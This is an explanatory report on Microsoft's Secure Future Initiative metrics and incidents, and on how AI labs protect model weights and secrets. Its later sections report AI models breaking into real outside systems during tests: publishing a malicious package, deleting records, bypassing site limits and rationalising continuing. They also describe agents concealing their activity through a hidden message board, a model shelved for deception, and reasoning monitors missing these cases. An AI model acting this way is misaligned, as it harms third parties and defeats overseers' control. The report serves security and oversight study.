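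Getting managers to report bad news is harder. A manager whose bonus depends on a good security record has a reason to avoid looking for flaws or to play down serious ones. Microsoft has tried to address this. Smith told Congress that the company wanted to reward every employee for finding and reporting security problems, an approach he compared to Toyota's methods for building reliable cars. Executives' bonuses can also depend on identifying risks as well as reducing them. Whether this works depends largely on what happens to the first manager who reports a problem that is expensive to fix, because colleagues will notice if that person's score falls, even if the policy is meant to reward reporting.

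Annual bonuses also come too early. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, but the decision did no visible harm until 2023, long after anyone rewarded for security in 2021 would have received the money. Microsoft can take back executives' pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts, but postponing maintenance to avoid an outage is unlikely to count as either. The company could hold back the security part of the bonus for three years, as it already does with executives' performance stock, and reduce it if investigators trace an intrusion to the executive's decisions. Executives would then have more reason to finish repairs, but also more reason to hope that investigators never find the cause, so someone else would have to control the investigation.

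## Judging whether Microsoft's latest overhaul is working

Microsoft's directors scored Satya Nadella above target for security in 2025, partly because of progress the company had measured itself. Outsiders depend on the same measurements, which Microsoft has published in four reports on the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) since September 2024. The reports are good evidence that Microsoft has done a lot of work, but they include very little about whether intruders now find it harder to get in or do less damage once inside.

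### Four progress reports

The table shows the figures that Microsoft highlighted each time. A dash means that it did not highlight one.

| | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives at their target | – | – | – | 3 |
| Objectives nearly complete | – | 5 of 28 | 5 of 28 | 3 |
| Objectives with "significant progress" | – | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Unused apps removed | 730,000 | – | 83,000 more | 1.4 million |
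| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million | 6.3 million in all | 560,000 more | – |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | All of production; "broad adoption" in everyday work | 92% of employees' productivity accounts | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
| Engineers' sentiment about security | – | – | Up 9 points since February 2024 | – |

In April 2025 Microsoft described five of its 28 objectives as nearly complete. Fifteen months later, it said three had reached their target state and another three were close, so the number finished or nearly finished had risen by only one. This small increase isn't damning, because the last systems to convert are usually old and difficult to convert. The next category down, "significant progress", was also wide. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft SFI update*, it meant that an objective was at least 66% done, so Microsoft could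 do a lot of work on one without changing the count.

Readers can't be sure the objectives stayed the same, either. Microsoft warns in its documentation that they might shift as threats change, and it lists 29 objectives there instead of 28. It didn't give a total in July 2026. A company should change its objectives when attackers change their methods, but it should then recalculate the earlier scores so that people can compare them with the new ones.

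Microsoft had also committed to quarterly reports, as Practical 365's *Practical Protection* noted. The gaps between them have been seven or eight months.

### Percentages of different things

Microsoft's earlier figure of 92% for phishing-resistant sign-in coverage isn't directly comparable with its later figure of 99.97%, because the first is a share of accounts and the second is a share of user-device pairs. Suppose 100 employees have three devices each, and eight employees can still use a weak sign-in method on one device. Microsoft would have fully protected 92% of the accounts but 97.3% of the pairs (292 of 300). Switching measures would raise the reported coverage by about five points without making anyone safer.

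The change of unit can't explain the whole increase, though. If 8% of accounts still had one unprotected device, employees would need more than 250 devices each for 99.97% of pairs to be protected. So Microsoft very probably protected most of the remaining accounts.

Neither figure covers accounts that are missing from Microsoft's count. In late 2023 Russian hackers got into the company's corporate email through an account without multifactor authentication in an old test tenant, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reported that Microsoft was still trying to remove them about four months after the break-in. Perfect coverage of employees' everyday accounts would not have kept them out. Deleting millions of unused tenants removes this kind of opening.

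Other figures are just as hard to compare. In November 2025 Microsoft said that the isolation of its build systems, which blocks direct access to public software registries, was about 89% complete. The closest figure it gave in July 2026 was 83% of build pipelines. The lower figure is probably due to a change in what Microsoft measured, not a loss of progress.

Whether a control is enforced also matters. By November 2025 Microsoft had put about 1.1 million resources, such as databases and storage accounts, behind a new network perimeter in "learning mode", and about 500,000 in enforced mode. Learning mode shows engineers what the new rules would block before they enforce them. This is a sensible way to start, and Google similarly logged forbidden traffic before BeyondCorp blocked it, but learning mode stops few intruders. In July Microsoft announced that network isolation was "scaling across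 1 million resources" without separating the two modes.

Microsoft has also changed how it reports the speed of repairs. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft promised at SFI's launch to halve the time it took to mitigate flaws in its cloud. Its progress reports instead give a "success rate" for mitigating them within a reduced time, which was 73% in April 2025 and 72% that November. Microsoft had extended the programme between those reports to more products and less severe flaws, so keeping the rate steady may well be an improvement. But readers can't tell from the rate whether the typical repair time has halved, or how long customers waited for the other 28% of repairs.

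### Activity, coverage and outcomes

Microsoft's measures are easier to judge when sorted by what they count.

| Kind of measure | Examples | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Engineers' time, courses completed, apps deleted | Microsoft spent effort on security | Whether the effort made an attack harder |
| Coverage | Sign-ins protected, services with standard logs | A control is in place on the systems counted | Whether it works, and what the remaining systems give access to |
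| Outcome | Flaws mitigated on time, intruders caught early | Attackers have less time or can reach less | How much of the change is due to SFI |

The best-known activity figure, "34,000 engineers", is an amount of work, not a headcount. In April 2025, Microsoft defined it as the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. All its engineers, product managers and designers would produce the same total by spending about a third of their time on this work. Microsoft has not explained which tasks count, so the figure might include work that engineers already did before SFI, such as installing patches. By November 2025, Microsoft had raised the figure to 35,000.

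Coverage figures are more useful because they describe the state of systems, and the less flattering ones are often the most informative. In November 2025, just over 72% of Microsoft's services fully met its standard for security logs. Microsoft never learned how Storm-0558 got its signing key because its logs were poor, so this gap matters more than the last fraction of a percent on sign-ins. Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing the figure.

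Microsoft acknowledged in its first report that it would never reach 100% on many of its standards, since the amount of work changes as engineers do it. In an appendix to the same report, less than five months after Nadella sent his memo, it marked two of the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations on its security culture "complete". A company can appoint officials and rewrite its review forms in that time, but it can hardly know whether its engineers' habits have changed.

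The staff survey should be the best evidence on that question, but Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) omits the questions, the starting score and the response rate. It reports a nine-point rise in "engineering sentiment around security" since February 2024. That starting point flatters the result, because Microsoft had disclosed the Russian intrusion the month before, and engineers may simply have felt better about security once that crisis was over.

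Few measures of outcomes are available. One of the better ones is the share of flaws that Microsoft finds before outsiders do. Its own researchers found more than 48% of the 1,096 flaws it published between January 2025 and its November report. If that share rises over several years, Microsoft is probably getting better at finding its own mistakes. In July 2026 Microsoft also reported that its engineers had confirmed more than 90% of the findings of an AI system that looks for weaknesses in its cloud services. This means the system raises few false alarms, but the figure doesn't measure how many weaknesses it misses.

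The number of flaws Microsoft patches is now almost useless as a measure of its progress. It patched 974 in September 2026, its largest monthly batch until then (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities*). In November it patched 1,094, including an Outlook flaw that attackers were already exploiting (Kovacs, 2026, *Exploited Outlook Zero-Day Among 1,094 Flaws Patched by Microsoft*). That one month's total is about as many as it published in most of 2025.

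The count of flaws rose because AI now finds them much faster, not because Microsoft's code became ten times worse in a year. By September, attackers had not exploited correspondingly more of them. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told Kapko that AI was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". The bulletin counts after 2002 had the same problem to a lesser degree.

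### What has gone wrong since

Incidents can reveal weaknesses that Microsoft's own measures miss, but some are much better evidence about SFI than others. A flaw in code from 2010 is poor evidence of how engineers behave now. A risky choice that leaders made or renewed after Nadella's memo is much better evidence, as is a slow or careless response to a warning.

| Case | Where the weakness came from | Response |
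|---|---|---|
| SharePoint attacks, July 2025 | Old design | Poor: the first patch was incomplete |
| China-based engineers on US defence systems, July 2025 | An old decision that Microsoft kept renewing | Fast, but only after publicity |
| Entra ID flaw, July 2025 | Old design | Fast |
| RC4 encryption, 2025 | Old design and a renewed decision | Slow |
| GitHub break-in, May 2026 | An employee's broad access to code | Fast, by GitHub's account |
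| SharePoint flaw missing from a bulletin, 2026 | Unclear | Poor: Microsoft omitted the warning |
| ConnectWise compromise, October 2026 | Another company's credentials | Microsoft published an analysis |

The Entra ID flaw was potentially the worst. Dirk-jan Mollema, a security researcher, discovered that he could have become an administrator in almost any customer's tenant. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for users when communicating with each other, and an old interface called Azure AD Graph did not properly check which tenant a token came from. An attacker could obtain a token in their own test tenant, alter it to name an administrator at another company, and gain access while leaving very little in the victim's logs.

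This flaw closely resembled the one behind the 2023 intrusion, when Microsoft's mail service failed to check what kind of account a signing key was for. Microsoft's standard libraries already validated tokens for most of its own applications, but one neglected interface left nearly everyone exposed.

Microsoft's response was much better than in 2023, although the design was bad and an outsider still had to find the problem. Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it within days and added further restrictions in August. The company said it had found no evidence of abuse and was already retiring the old technology under SFI.

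Microsoft did worse with SharePoint Server, which customers run on their own machines. A researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in May 2025. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, but attackers found a way around them and were breaking into servers around the world by 18 July. Microsoft acknowledged that the patches had only partly fixed the flaws, began issuing better ones on 20 July, and attributed attacks to three China-based groups. The cloud version of SharePoint was not affected.

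The intruders also stole keys that SharePoint servers use to recognise genuine data, so an owner who installed the new patch but kept the old keys could still be vulnerable.

*US cyber agency warns over forgotten SharePoint flaw* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that Microsoft mistakenly left a serious SharePoint flaw out of its May 2026 bulletin, and that attackers were exploiting it by early July. In September attackers exploited another SharePoint flaw. CISA gave federal agencies until 28 September to fix it and told them to check their servers for signs of intrusion (eSecurity Planet, *SharePoint CVE-2026-65660 Exploited as CISA Deadline Hits*, 2026). Most of SFI's published measures concern Microsoft's own accounts, networks and cloud, so they could all improve with little benefit to customers who run SharePoint themselves.

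Microsoft's use of engineers in China is the best test of culture on the list because no technical control failed. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that these engineers helped maintain Defense Department cloud systems through US-based "digital escorts", who had security clearances but often lacked the expertise to tell whether an instruction was harmful. Microsoft said it followed the government's rules and that the engineers had no direct access to customers' data. It stopped using China-based teams for this work within days of the report.

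No public evidence shows that anyone used the arrangement for spying, and it began years before SFI. But Microsoft's leaders let it continue for more than a year after Nadella ordered staff to put security first, and they ended it when a journalist publicly reported it. As with Windows Recall, Microsoft made the right choice only after outsiders objected.

RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s, is a harder case. An intruder with an ordinary account on a company's network can request data encrypted with a more powerful account's password, then try to guess that password offline. RC4 makes the guessing easier. Hackers used this technique against the hospital group Ascension, according to ITPro's *US senator calls for Microsoft FTC probe over gross cybersecurity negligence*. Senator Ron Wyden blamed Microsoft for still supporting RC4 by default after experts had warned about it for more than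 a decade.

Microsoft responded that disabling RC4 at once would break many customers' systems. CybersecAsia reported that Microsoft planned to turn RC4 off by default in new Windows Server 2025 domains from early 2026 and phase it out elsewhere. The objection is fair, but a decade would have been long enough to phase RC4 out gradually.

An employee at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, installed a malicious extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Intruders then copied about 3,800 internal code repositories. GitHub detected and disclosed the breach on the same day and replaced critical secrets, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026). The company believed that customers' repositories and data were unaffected. The attackers were reportedly asking at least $50,000 for what they had taken, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories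 breached*. GitHub's response looks good, but it is less reassuring that one employee's computer gave access to so much code, as a developer's had at Google in 2009.

The ConnectWise case is mostly evidence about ConnectWise's security rather than Microsoft's. A group aligned with the Chinese state obtained credentials belonging to ConnectWise's cloud backup application and tried them at more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026). Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) explains that the group used an AI agent called ARTEX to work faster. The 2,250 figure counts tenants where the group tried to sign in, not tenants it broke into, and better protection of Microsoft's own employees would not have prevented those attempts.

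The cases suggest that Microsoft now repairs its own cloud quickly but still struggles to patch products that customers run themselves. They also suggest that many old designs remain, as Microsoft acknowledges in SFI's objectives. There is less evidence that its leaders look for bad arrangements before a journalist, researcher or senator points them out.

### Why one breach or one quiet year proves little

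Suppose a successful overhaul would cut the chance of a serious breach from 50% a year to 25%, and an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the overhaul worked or did nothing. If a serious breach follows in the first year, the observer should still put the chance that the overhaul worked at 33%. A first year without a serious breach should raise that chance to 60%, and even three such years in a row should raise it only to 77%.

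Real cases are harder to judge than this, because intruders may go unnoticed in a year that seems quiet. Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's network in 2021, but that year would have looked free of attacks by the group. SFI has added hundreds of rules for detecting attacks, so Microsoft should now find some intrusions that it would once have missed. If it discloses them, its record will look worse because its defences have improved. Attackers are also getting better tools, so even a steady number of breaches might mean that security has improved.

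The details of a breach are better evidence of whether the overhaul is working than the fact that a breach happened. A breach is evidence that the controls work if Microsoft catches the intruder within an hour, in one isolated tenant, but evidence that they don't if the intruder spends months reading executives' mail through a weakness Microsoft had already recorded.

Outside observers have judged the same record differently. TechTarget found security experts cautiously positive about the first report. Alex Stamos, security chief at SentinelOne, a Microsoft competitor, praised the new deputies and reviews but said he had seen no practical or technical improvements yet, and asked for a full account of the Russian intrusion. His request was reasonable, but his criticism of the engineering was too harsh even then, because Microsoft had already moved its signing keys into hardware and automated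 their replacement.

Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, argues that Microsoft takes security seriously only when the government forces it to, and that this pressure disappeared with the Cyber Safety Review Board. He cites a 2022 report in The Information that older managers resisted when Charlie Bell, then the new security chief, tried to make them respond faster to flaws. His evidence that Microsoft has since relaxed is weaker. He relies largely on Bell's departure and on how much Nadella wrote about selling security products when he announced it, and Microsoft has kept expanding its controls since then. But Uren's explanation fits the case of the China-based engineers well, and the main test will be whether Microsoft finishes its expensive, unglamorous objectives with nobody in government checking.

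### Evidence to request from Microsoft

An outside judge with access to the company should ask for:

1. The definition of every objective and percentage, with earlier figures recalculated whenever the definition changed.
2. A list of the accounts, interfaces and services that each control does not yet cover, with their owners, their age and what an intruder could reach through them.
3. The results of the same simulated attack, run each year by outsiders, including how far they got and how long Microsoft took to notice.
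4. The full range of repair times for serious flaws, the oldest ones still open, and how many patches Microsoft had to issue twice.
5. Every release that a security objection delayed in the past year, and every objection that an executive overruled.
6. The survey's questions, starting scores and response rates, with separate results for the teams that run the oldest systems.
7. A root-cause account of each major incident that names the decision behind the weakness and the date when anyone at Microsoft first knew of it.

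## What AI labs must protect and how they do it now

Storm-0558 stole a signing key, and the Aurora intruders took the source code of a login system. Both are small enough to be copied out of a company in seconds. AI labs hold similar secrets, but their most valuable asset is a model's weights, an enormous file that is harder to steal. Labs also run AI agents that can break into other organisations' systems, so they have to control what leaves their networks as well as keep intruders out.

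### What a thief could take

| Asset | What a thief gains | Whether the lab can undo the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | A working copy of the model | No |
| Training methods and code | Much of the knowledge needed to build a similar model | No |
| User data | Private conversations and customers' documents | No |
| Credentials given to AI agents | Whatever access the agent had | Partly, by revoking them |

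RAND, a US research organisation, warns that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The attacker could run the model on other computers, without the lab's monitoring or its filters for dangerous requests. The lab could not revoke the copied weights as Microsoft could revoke its stolen signing key.

The credentials are a newer problem. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running programs and signing in to services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by April the company was using so many agents that traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access no longer suited them. Anthropic now tells outside testers to keep the keys for accessing a model outside the environment where the model works, presumably so the model cannot read or leak them.

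### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. The sizes in the table are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
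| 3 | A cybercrime gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. A lab that has blocked 35 of them may still be at a low security level if an ordinary criminal could use one of the other three.

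Labs do not publish which level they have reached, as a speaker pointed out in *Security*, a talk published by the safety research group FAR.AI on data centres and model weights. She also said labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that targeted the company specifically. That aim was below level 4 and arguably below level 3, which includes insiders. Anthropic has added a good deal of protection since. Probably no lab has reached level 5, because even the requirements are new. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out what an AI data centre would need, appeared only in 2026.

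### Why weights are slow to steal

The size of the weights helps the defender because large files take longer to copy. At 1 gigabyte per second, a thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes, probably before anyone had looked at an alert. At 1 megabyte per second, the copy would take about 23 days. If the lab noticed after a week, the thief would have about 30% of the file, and an incomplete set of weights is usually worth very little.

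A lab can often work within such a limit because the text a model produces is tiny compared with the model itself. One megabyte per second is well over 100,000 words per second, which is enough for many research clusters, though a data centre that serves millions of customers would need more.

The limit has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined, because a thief with ten connections, each allowed 1 megabyte per second, would need just over two days instead of 23. The thief could also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. Cutting it to a quarter of its size would reduce 23 days to about six, but the thief would have to do that work on the lab's own computers and might be noticed. A traffic limit only slows a theft, so someone has to watch the traffic to catch it before it finishes. The limit does nothing to stop someone who walks out with a disk.

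### Why training methods get no such protection

A file of source code might be a few megabytes, so a limit of 1 megabyte per second would delay its theft by only a few seconds. The ideas behind the code can fit in one sentence. A researcher who learns that a rival's expensive experiment failed, or which of two training methods worked better, can save months of work.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five-level approach to this kind of knowledge. It identifies 44 ways to steal it, in nine categories, and notes that some insights can be picked up from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A lab can confine its weights to a few data centres, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and the memories of employees, who can take what they know to a competitor without copying anything.

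Labs can still limit how many people know a given method. They divide secret projects into compartments, so that only employees assigned to a project can read its documents or discuss it. This hurts research, because someone outside the compartment may have the idea that would fix a problem inside it. A lab therefore has to choose a few insights to protect this way. RAND's framework helps with that choice because it describes the protection a given insight would need against a given attacker, rather than recommending equal protection for everything.

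### What the labs say they do

Anthropic has published the most recent detail. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company was worried that its new Mythos models were good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. By the end of August, Anthropic said it had:

- reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data;
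- set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default;
- required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, much as BeyondCorp does for employees;
- retired old infrastructure settings and shared internal services;
- tightened the isolated environments in which it runs its workloads, and recorded more of what happens on its machines.

Blocking outgoing traffic by default is stronger than slowing it down, because a thief must first find a route that the company has approved. The two work well together, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it was also limiting the rate of outgoing traffic so that the size of the weights would make them slow to steal.

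Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Microsoft made a similar sacrifice in 2002. But Anthropic did not publish the criteria or say how many accounts could access the model weights before and after these changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder the weights are to steal.

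In its main public description of its research infrastructure, published in June 2024, OpenAI said that more than one person had to approve access to stored research weights and that its research network could connect only to approved internet addresses. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects. Anthropic's 2025 protections, like OpenAI's, required a second person to authorise access to weights.

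Google DeepMind can draw on the controls that Google built after Aurora, including its rule that nobody can access sensitive data alone. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels as targets. It recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks, and roughly level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models and don't show what security Google DeepMind has in place.

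The three labs reveal much less about their insider-risk programmes, which look for employees who misuse their access. Some secrecy is reasonable, since knowing what triggers an alert would help a thief avoid detection. But it leaves outsiders with little evidence of how well the labs guard against insider theft, which Google failed to stop in 2022.

### The engineer who was allowed in

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The material described the chips, other hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. A young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him when he began uploading the files, and in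 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Business Today (2026) reported that prosecutors pointed to documents about copying and improving Google's computing platform for China's needs.

The 2024 indictment alleged that he copied text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network. Google did not discover these uploads until the end of 2023.

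Ding was a known employee on a managed laptop, opening files that his job allowed him to see, so he presumably passed every BeyondCorp check. A traffic limit would not have helped either, because 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, which would take six seconds to send at the slower speed in the example above. Google might have stopped him by blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, or by giving him access to fewer files. An alert for repeated document uploads might have caught him within weeks.

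His legal position has changed several times in 2026, and older accounts of the case are out of date:

1. In January a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.
2. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand.
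3. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, though Business Today gives it as $25,000.
4. By 19 October he was appealing, and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five Chinese entities.

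Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped Ding's defence against the espionage charges, but it is alarming for AI labs. If a disorganised employee could take 2,000 pages from a company with some of the best access controls in the industry, a careful one with a foreign agency's help could probably take more.

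### Models that broke into other systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment. Anthropic found three incidents in that search and a fourth in August.

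| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real |
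| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

An outside partner had built all four tests, in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the partner had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

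Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to this operational mistake, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Anthropic corrected its account in six weeks and published much more of its evidence than Microsoft, which took six months to correct its account of the stolen key.

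In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Better training may lower that rate further, but a lab can't rely on training alone while the rate is anywhere near 30%. It also can't rely on software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. One such monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A closed network connection would have prevented the incident regardless of the model's reasoning.

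The April security effort had missed this risk. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, and had relied largely on the set-up of the test environment as its one layer of defence. It says its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents. This is true in the sense that nobody broke out of Anthropic's network, but Anthropic had given the partner models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off and had not made sure that someone checked the connection. It now asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation, state what the model may access, and monitor every run with a system that can stop it.

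The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Checking for accidental internet connections would not have prevented these actions.

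In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, in which models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some also used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Several of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and briefed the White House, which then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

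*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. This is a strong measure, but a model tested without the web may behave differently once customers connect it. The measure also leaves gaps. The most serious incidents happened in partners' test environments, where Anthropic depends on the partners to follow the new rules, and some of the October cases came from employees' ordinary use of Claude, which the suspension does not cover.

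## Applying the lessons in an AI lab

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted other work in 2026 to secure their systems, so an AI lab can do some of what Microsoft and Google did. The table covers the six main changes those companies made. A change carries over fully to an AI lab if the lab meets the condition that made it work originally.

| Move | What made it work | Does a lab meet the condition? | Verdict |
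|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investigation | Investigators chose their own questions | Only if the lab gives up control | In part |
| Halt to feature work | A plan was ready, and leaders let the work overrun | Yes, for some weeks | Whole |
| Release gate | Reviewers outside the schedule could withhold approval | Yes, but much of the danger comes before release | In part |
| Access by user and device | Leaders backed it for years, and moving was easy | Yes for employees, no for AI agents | In part |
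| Credentials that resist theft | The company switched the old methods off | Yes | Whole |
| Named accountability | Executives had to accept a risk in their own names | Yes for the names; bonuses would do little | In part |

### An investigation the lab cannot steer

The Cyber Safety Review Board was useful because Microsoft could not choose the board's questions. No outside body investigates AI labs this way today. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents coordinated through a hidden message board and concealed what they were doing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. OpenAI investigated its own agents, and Anthropic then searched its own test records. An internal team can explain how an agent got out, but it is poorly placed to say that its employer was running such tests too soon.

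OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to support independent assessments. Without waiting for governments, a lab can hire outsiders, promise in advance to publish their findings, and have them report to the directors instead of the security chief. It probably can't reproduce the Board's comparison with competitors, who would have little reason to share information with a rival's consultants. Lawyers may also obstruct the assessment. Republican attorneys general have warned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to preserve records about the hacking, according to a headline in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. A company that expects to be in court has a reason to claim legal privilege, as Microsoft did when the Board asked about its misleading post.

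*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared US security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The rules worked less well when any of four elements was weak: capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance, or enforcement. An investigation that a lab commissions can provide some of the checks on compliance, but no enforcement.

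### Stopping research instead of features

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows what a halt looks like when research is what has to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access.
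2. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
3. It restored a restricted way of running code, then checked each workload separately before letting it resume.
4. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

By 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some small experimental runs were still on hold in September. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, though OpenAI has not said how many people moved or who could refuse a restart.

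Restarting workloads one at a time avoids the problems of a fixed end date. Microsoft could not easily have done this with Windows, where all the teams were building one product.

The usual objection to pausing is that a lab's rivals are too close. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced model updates in the week OpenAI released its delayed model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had fallen behind in its pace of releases. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

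The delay doesn't seem to have been ruinous for OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that eight days after the launch, Astra was so heavily used that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A lab with a weaker model might suffer more from the same delay, but a halt of a few weeks is clearly possible.

### Gates before training as well as release

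A new AI model has a release date, as Windows did, so a reviewer can hold it back. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authority and of reporting what it had done.

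This is good evidence that a lab's gate can stop a product, and Microsoft has published nothing as clear about its own reviewers. The comparison is loose, though, because Jain objected to how the model behaved, while Microsoft's reviewers looked for flaws that would let an intruder in. That difference is smaller than it sounds, since at Hugging Face, models exceeded their authority. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and could keep selling it.

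It is hard to tell how strict the standard for release is. The Next Web noted that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with monitoring that can stop it, even though OpenAI admits the model sometimes tries to evade oversight.

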